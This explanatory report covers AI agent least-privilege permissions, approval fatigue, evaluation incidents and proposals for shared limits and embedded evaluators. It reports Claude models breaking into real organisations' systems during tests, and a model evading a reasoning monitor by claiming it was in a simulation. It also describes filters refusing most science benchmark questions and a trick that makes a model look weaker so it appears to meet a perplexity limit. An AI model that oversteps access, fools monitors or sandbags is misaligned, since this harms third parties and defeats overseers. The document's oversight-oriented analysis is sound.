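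Outside testers also encountered these filters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions set by the testing firm Vals AI, and about 35 per cent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent work. These tests contain far more science than ordinary use does, so the figures are consistent with Anthropic's finding that more than 95 per cent of sessions were unaffected by the filters. The refusals also complicate measurement, so Vals AI published two scores for the model, one that counted the weaker model's substitute answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

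### The rights an invoice agent needs

Neither method stops an agent from paying the wrong person, since a payment instruction looks harmless to a classifier and requires no dangerous knowledge. Limits on an agent's actions address this. The main principle behind them is least privilege, meaning that a program or person should have only the rights needed to do the job.

The furniture importer gave its agent access to the whole mailbox and the bank account, with authority to pay any invoice up to $5,000. The job requires much less. If the firm receives 300 invoices a month averaging $800, they total about $12,000 per working day.

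| Part of the job | Right the agent needs | Right to remove | What the removal prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting invoices | Reading one mail folder | Reading the rest of the mailbox | Leaking contracts or staff letters |
| Raising a query | Writing to the firm's bookkeeper | Writing to anyone else | Promising delivery dates, or sending attachments to strangers |
| Checking an invoice | Reading orders and supplier records | Changing them | Replacing a supplier's bank details with a fraudster's |
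| Paying | Paying listed suppliers, up to $5,000 each time | Adding a new payee | Paying a forged invoice into an unknown account |
| Paying all day | Spending up to $20,000 a day | Making unlimited payments | Many small losses adding up to a large one |
| Connecting | Reaching the mail, accounts and bank systems | Reaching the rest of the internet | Sending data out or fetching unknown software |
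| Logging in | Its own login, renewed daily | Using the clerk's login | Acting in the clerk's name |
| Running | One copy, for an hour a day | Starting more copies or running all night | Duplicate payments and a large computing bill |

A person would still approve any change to a supplier's bank details and any payment above, say, $2,000.

The daily budget matters more than the limit on each payment. With only the $5,000 limit, 100 fraudulent invoices could cost the firm $500,000, but the budget limits losses to $20,000 a day. The budget has to apply to the whole bank account, because ten copies of the agent with separate budgets could spend $200,000 a day.

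The bank or the accounts software should enforce these limits. If they were only instructions in the agent's prompt, the model might misread them or ignore them because of deceptive text on an invoice. Such text would not affect a list of approved payees. The list would not stop an approved supplier from billing for chairs it never delivered, so the firm still has to check deliveries.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes finer limits than most in the table. The accounts system could hide the parts of a supplier's record that the agent doesn't need. If the agent starts a helper to read scanned invoices, the helper should have no access to the bank.

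### Harm avoided and tasks lost

An agent's permissions are easier to limit when it does only one job. A general office assistant may summarise a report and then repair a database, and permissions that cover both tasks are too broad for either. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) discusses an attack through a coding agent that read-only access would have prevented. But the user's next task was to fix broken software, which requires write access.

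In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested a system that chooses an agent's permissions separately for each task. The test used 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments, each task labelled with the minimum set of permissions it needed out of 15. High-risk permissions counted for three points, medium-risk for two and low-risk for one, so an agent with every permission had an exposure of 31 points. Exposure fell by 27.9 per cent when each agent had only the permissions its department might need, and by 84.4 per cent when a small model also read the task and predicted which permissions were necessary.

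However, 21 per cent of the tasks in the test set lost at least one permission they needed, and would either fail or wait for a person to grant it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model that Noyan tried in the same role, blocked 11 per cent of tasks but gave unnecessary permissions to 42 per cent, against 23 per cent for the small model at the same settings. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should block fewer than 10 per cent, and neither model met that limit.

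The 84.4 per cent figure counts every permission removed, including those removed by mistake, so a system that granted nothing would score 100. It also measures only the rights left available to the agent, as Noyan did not run attacks to see how much damage they would do. The test set had only 100 tasks, all from one fictional company. Still, the gap between 27.9 and 84.4 is large enough to suggest that most of an office agent's excess power comes from rights its department needs at some point but its current task does not.

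Few evaluations report both security and task completion so plainly. *MetaPermit* (2026) points out that a defence can keep the rate of successful attacks very low by preventing the agent from doing anything, so it counts the cases that are both secure and complete. However, *Ajar* (2026) finds that excess permissions do not show up in the rate of successful attacks or of finished tasks, because an agent may hold a dangerous right throughout a test without using it.

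### Approvals that nobody reads

When designers cannot predict which rights a task needs, they usually have the agent ask the user. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's finding that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of these requests. Most of the requests may well have been harmless, but in a survey of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said that they read the prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" to make them go away. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software workers, warns that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue, so a system that learns from past approvals could grant rights nobody meant to give.

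Even users who read an approval request carefully may not be able to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that the approval step contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tried to reduce the number of approval prompts by letting people set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on a model to review them, and the third set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting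 and reading private information.

About 60 per cent of the overreaching actions went through in the group that set its own rules, compared with roughly 40 per cent when people approved each action and 46 per cent when a model reviewed them. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and a person approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran under these rules. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. All three designs let the agent finish most of its proper work, but none blocked more than about 60 per cent of the overreaching actions.

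In commercial products, the usual alternative to constant permission prompts is an automatic reviewer that users have little control over, according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). A more promising approach is to let an agent work freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where its mistakes can do little harm. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut the number of prompts in its coding agent by 84 per cent, but adds that the approach works only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

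### Four tests with an open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The company disclosed a fourth incident in September. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

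The four incidents occurred across seven test runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the most damaging incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Software that Claude Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

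Finding the incidents afterwards took far more work than checking the connection beforehand would have. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test runs and missed the fourth incident. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious.

Most of the usual protections were deliberately absent. Testers switch off the hacking classifiers to measure everything a model can do, so the sealed environment was the main barrier. Anthropic later tested the missing protections and found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely, while the classifiers in Anthropic's coding agent would have blocked two. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterward caught two of the incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and the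 monitor also treated this as true.

The models' own judgement was an unreliable last safeguard. One internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the test. Opus 4.7 recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that suited their task and had been reckless in pursuing the task. In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic found no single cause, and METR agreed to investigate independently.

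In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence and set out new rules for its testing partners. Test environments have no internet access by default, and the keys that connect them to the model are kept outside. Partners must verify the settings before every evaluation and check that the exercise can be solved, since a model facing an impossible task tends to look for other routes. A live monitor ends any run that goes out of bounds. Prompts must now say "You should not access the internet", so the instruction is clear even if someone has left the connection open.

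## Agreeing on shared limits and checking compliance

Anthropic could impose its new testing rules without its rivals' agreement because they apply only to Anthropic and its partners. A shared limit would require rival developers to agree on a measure, and each measure would make a different developer reach the limit first.

### Three developers and three yardsticks

Three hypothetical developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, are negotiating shared limits. Alder owns the most chips and trains the largest models. Birch has better pretraining methods, so its models predict text better with less compute. Cedar starts with a modest base model and improves it with a lot of reinforcement learning. All three use the same tokenizer and test text, so their perplexity scores are comparable.

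| Yardstick | Proposed limit | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At most 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁶ (past the limit) | 2 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| Log-perplexity | No lower than 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.74 (past the limit) | 0.86 |
| 50 per cent time horizon | At most 24 hours | 12 hours | 8 hours | 30 hours (past the limit) |

Each limit stops only one of the three developers, so any one limit would pass by two votes to one. Requiring models to stay within all three limits would stop every developer, and a rule that applied only to models that broke two limits would stop none of them.

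In practice, the developers are negotiating over which of them must stop first, and by how many months. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a compute limit would stop Alder now, Birch in about seven months and Cedar in about 13. If time horizons keep doubling every 131 days, a time-horizon limit would stop Cedar now, Alder in a little over four months and Birch in about seven. The leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so each developer has a reason to look for technical faults in the measure that would stop it first. Some of those faults are real, which makes it hard to tell an honest objection from a self-interested one.

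### What the companies propose

In November 2026, Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that developers commit to common limits, measured by perplexity and other tests. They would stay within a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning that a model writes down. He expects models that score 0.68 to 0.70 to be harder to audit and better at noticing when they are being tested. OpenAI's leaders also want monitorability to be the criterion for passing the first threshold, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

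Pachocki gives no value for the first limit and does not define how good the monitoring has to be. The second omission may cause more trouble. A monitor might catch 99 per cent of the sabotage that testers stage but a much smaller share of real sabotage, if models recognise the staging. Developers would then argue about how to test monitors, as they already do about how to test models.

The proposal has some support. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus in a personal capacity, who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Cotra of METR wants other companies to publish their scores too, and Microsoft has done so, though publishing a score is a much smaller step than accepting a ceiling.

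Amodei's September plan starts with checking and leaves the choice of a measure until later. Companies would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks these steps could happen in a different order, but giving evaluators this access is the only step that Anthropic can take alone.

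In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI may improve itself, so that people always remain involved, and would control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Anthropic had published a more detailed proposal for such a law in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists a risk report at least every six months, notice of serious security incidents within 15 days, civil penalties for false statements, and an agency with the power to block risky models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that federal law override state law only on the safety functions the federal law covers.

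Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic prefers limits defined by capability tests but has not named one. He also notes that the company told investors its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". This disclaimer may be ordinary legal caution, since Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run, but it means investors and rivals cannot treat the essays as commitments.

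Other executives have backed Amodei but not the same mechanism. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Elon Musk of xAI wants competitors to review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was willing to slow down alongside rival labs.

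Pachocki, Amodei and the chief scientist of Meta AI all signed the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. By September it had more than 1,300 signatures, according to El Destape's *La alarmante carta que firmaron más de 1300 empleados de la IA*. The letter asks only for the tools for pacing, so signing it did not require agreement on a yardstick, limit or date. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, who also signed, added that he would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

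### What the governments have accepted

President Trump rejected the slowdown. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Later that month Trump offered the industry terms that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

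Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei's side of trying to hold back China's AI with technological barriers and to shut the country out of global AI governance. Amodei notes that the White House has nonetheless moved to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Of the three, only the European Union has a binding compute threshold for general-purpose models. The duties that apply above that threshold don't limit how capable a model may be, so a European rule that matched OpenAI's proposal would be a new kind of law.

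### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that executives from Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended but did not sign.

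Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control. They are easiest to understand through an example, such as the tests in which Claude models reached the internet because nobody had closed the connection.

- Internal controls should stop models from getting into outside systems. Here, that means software that blocks the connection and an alarm if a model gets through.
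- An internal team should confirm that the controls work and that somebody fixes any faults. It would try the connection before each test.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls, for example by checking a sample of test environments.
- An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from everyone involved and see that the company fixes the problems.

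With several parties checking the same connection, somebody would probably have found it open sooner.

The accord leaves out most of what a shared limit would require. It sets no measure of a model's power and no threshold, so a company could fully implement all four layers and still train a model of any capability. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Trump called the accord morally binding, but AI Central, a newsletter critical of the big labs, adds that it has no deadlines and no consequences for a company that ignores it. The reports go to the company's own board, so rivals would not learn from the accord alone whether another signatory's controls work.

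The accord's most useful clause for pacing may be the signatories' promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Altman has said that a discussion about perplexity could further these goals, according to Mowshowitz. Microsoft has already published a score on OpenAI's test text but did not sign the accord, so the meetings may lack one of the companies best prepared for that discussion. Trump also said he was considering a 10-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he named no members and did not explain how it would work.

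### Evaluators inside the companies

Somebody would have to check that companies kept to a common limit. To check a limit on perplexity, an outside evaluator would run the agreed text through every large base model a company had, including unreleased ones. To check a waiting period, the evaluator would compare the date each model finished training with the logs of the researchers who used it. Both checks require access inside the company, which is the main argument for embedded evaluators.

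Anthropic compares the independent evaluators working inside the company to the examiners whom regulators place permanently inside large banks, because a bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer. It concedes that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. When Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement on 12 September, Altman promised the same "employee-like access", as quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*.

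Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, gave the first details. Six METR employees have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

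OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other organisations. Two of the four have published their own accounts of the terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
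|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, safety practices, incidents and risk management | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Duration | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI makes available |
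| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports, with limits on the use of what employees say | Transluce controls the text but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Only within narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
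| Right to comment on redactions | METR can say publicly that a cut was excessive | Apollo can explain how cuts affect its conclusions | Transluce can say if cuts meaningfully affected its conclusions |

METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, choosing its own priorities within that run. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that the scope of a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring has not yet been agreed. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study the internal workings of models during training. Mowshowitz regards this as closer to contract work than to assessment, because the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

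The rule on what employees say could greatly affect what Apollo can publish. If an approved engineer told Apollo that a model had tried to switch off a monitor, Apollo could not publish that unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but in that case readers would learn only that OpenAI had not confirmed something.

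Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz says the same of all four agreements. He adds that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and he considers checking this an evaluator's main job. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. In an NPR report, which HeadTopics reposted as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

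Time and staff also limit what evaluators can find. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents. They had six days on site. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than that of human researchers. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

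Neither Anthropic's terms with METR nor OpenAI's terms with Transluce were written to enforce a shared limit, but METR's come closer to allowing it. Such a limit most needs to cover unreleased models. If an unreleased Anthropic model exceeded the limit, METR could probably report that without permission, even if Anthropic removed the score. In the same situation at OpenAI, Transluce could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives its full findings, but not the public or OpenAI's rivals.

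Delays before publication raise a similar problem. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use. But if a company has broken an agreed limit, a delay would let it carry on while its rivals held back, so an agreement would have to treat the two cases differently.

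### Scores that developers cannot compare or trust

OpenAI and Microsoft can compare perplexity scores only because they share a tokenizer and a test text. For other companies, the usual solution is to measure bits per byte on texts that no developer has trained on. An evaluator embedded in each company could run this test on closed models, whose probabilities outsiders cannot see.

Mowshowitz suggests a simpler start, in which each company would publish the scores of its own successive models and nobody would compare companies at first. A limit could also apply to each developer's own scores. For example, a developer might agree not to improve its log-perplexity by more than 5 per cent a year. Alder could then go from 0.80 to 0.76, and Birch from 0.74 to about 0.70. The choice of tokenizer would not affect the percentages, because converting to bits per byte multiplies all of one developer's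 scores by the same number. However, equal percentages do not mean equal gains in ability, and the rule would let Birch keep its lead.

A ceiling also gives developers a reason to make their models look weaker than they are. Suppose a company trained its model to reserve a tenth of its probability for nonsense tokens. Every correct token would then get 0.9 times its former probability, and the log-perplexity would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. A model at 0.70 would score 0.81 and appear to comply with a limit that forbids scores below 0.75. When the company ran the model for its own use, it could discard the nonsense tokens and recover the original performance.

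An evaluator who saw only the final score would miss this, but one who could read the training code and test checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) would have a good chance of finding it. METR will be able to sample checkpoints at OpenAI. Other tricks, such as leaving out training data that resembles the test text, are harder to prove, so an agreement would need several test texts and some task tests.

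Companies could also choose a lenient evaluator. Anthropic's June proposal would require evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer. It would also create a system for rating and assigning them, to prevent what The Decoder calls "evaluator shopping". An agency that assigned evaluators would need enough qualified ones to choose from, but the same few organisations already appear in most of these agreements.

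### Trade secrets, competition law and securities law

Competitors can tell how good a company's research is from its perplexity scores. Pachocki acknowledges this drawback and thinks the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs it. For companies that disagree, an evaluator could publish only whether a model is within the limit. Rivals would then have to trust the evaluator, much as investors trust an auditor who has seen accounts they have not.

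An evaluator may hold the secrets of several companies, which makes it a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key that gives access to public models, and later methodically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Anthropic's precautions include binding agreements and an information barrier between the six evaluators and their METR colleagues, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic also usually withholds model architecture, but may share it when the stakes justify it. Without the architecture, an evaluator might be unable to estimate training compute from a model's size and would have to rely on hardware records.

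An agreement among rivals to slow down could also break competition law, because companies that jointly hold back a better product may be acting as a cartel. Two people with knowledge of the matter told The Irish Times that Anthropic and OpenAI feared this. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. The cleanest solution is for the government to impose the limit, since companies would then be obeying a law rather than making a private agreement. The White House Accord does not impose a limit, and because it is voluntary, it does not change competition law.

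Securities law obstructs even the publication of scores. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic is in a quiet period after its stock market listing, which restricts what it can say to the public until 14 December. American law also lets investors sue over omissions from the documents a company files before selling shares. If Anthropic published perplexity scores now, shareholders could ask why the filing left them out. The risk of lawsuits will remain after the quiet period ends. A law requiring every frontier developer to report the same figures in the same form would reduce that risk, because companies would no longer choose what to disclose.

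### Developers who publish their weights

Anyone can measure the perplexity of a model once its weights are public, but by then the weights can't be recalled if the model exceeds a limit. The check therefore has to happen before the weights are published. Hassabis's proposed standards body would test frontier models before release, and could test both open and closed models.

Such a body could not reach developers in countries outside the agreement, and it would add costs for small developers inside it. If an internal audit team and an outside evaluator cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10 per cent for one that earns $50 million. California avoids some of this burden by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. A rule on dangerous capability could not simply copy that exemption, because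 a small company can publish a strong model.

### Who should write the rules

The cost to small developers has led to charges of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The newsletter AI Central argues that if Congress turned the White House Accord into law, its signatories would comply from the first day because they already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, while developers of open models and mid-sized competitors would have to build these from scratch. It reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has also described the labs' safety campaign as an attempt to lock out competitors.

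The charge that such rules protect the leading companies is more convincing against audit duties than against a ceiling. Audits cost the largest companies relatively little. A ceiling holds back the leading company most, because it has to stop there while the others catch up. If the ceiling were measured on OpenAI's test text, which is its own code, OpenAI might well reach it first. A ceiling would still protect the leaders from being overtaken by a newcomer with a much better model.

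Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting the industry design its own regulation. He argues that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose severe fines. Without that force, he expects evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in a fraud scandal. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so he argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth of that for similar work alongside its staff will eventually apply for a job there. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

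Donations could partly resolve the worry about pay. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and paying all six evaluators $400,000 each would cost $2.4 million a year. Donors could therefore match Anthropic's entry-level salaries, though not the sums that companies offer their best engineers. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, and OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. None of this answers Gyges, because no law would stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement if METR published something that badly damaged the company. Anthropic's own legislative proposals would make evaluators compulsory, which is close to what Karpf says is missing, but he does not want the companies to choose the terms.

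Karpf cites former FTC chair Lina Khan, who thinks the agency could do much more with its existing powers. It has begun to use some of them. AI Central reports that on 30 September the FTC disclosed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over their disclosure and containment practices, and that it plans to compel testimony from executives and METR. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Investigations and lawsuits can force a company to hand over evidence that a voluntary evaluator might never see. But they mostly come after something has gone wrong, and they do not set a common limit.

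### Distrust between states

Embedded evaluators are hard to use between rival countries. Neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other's experts employee-like access to its best laboratories, where they could learn the methods as well as check compliance with the limits. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping American export controls on chips. To China, this can look like a request to slow down when it is already behind, which is roughly the Global Times' complaint.

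The incident hotline is a modest start. If one government's agents escaped and attacked the other's networks, it could use the hotline to warn the other government and keep it from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. The hotline would not show either government whether the other had passed a limit.

Compute is probably the measure that rival states could check with the least risk to their secrets, because inspectors could count chips and meter a data centre's electricity use without reading its code. But it is a worse predictor of what a finished model can do than perplexity or task tests. American companies and the two governments may therefore need different measures, one taken inside the laboratories and one at the data centres.
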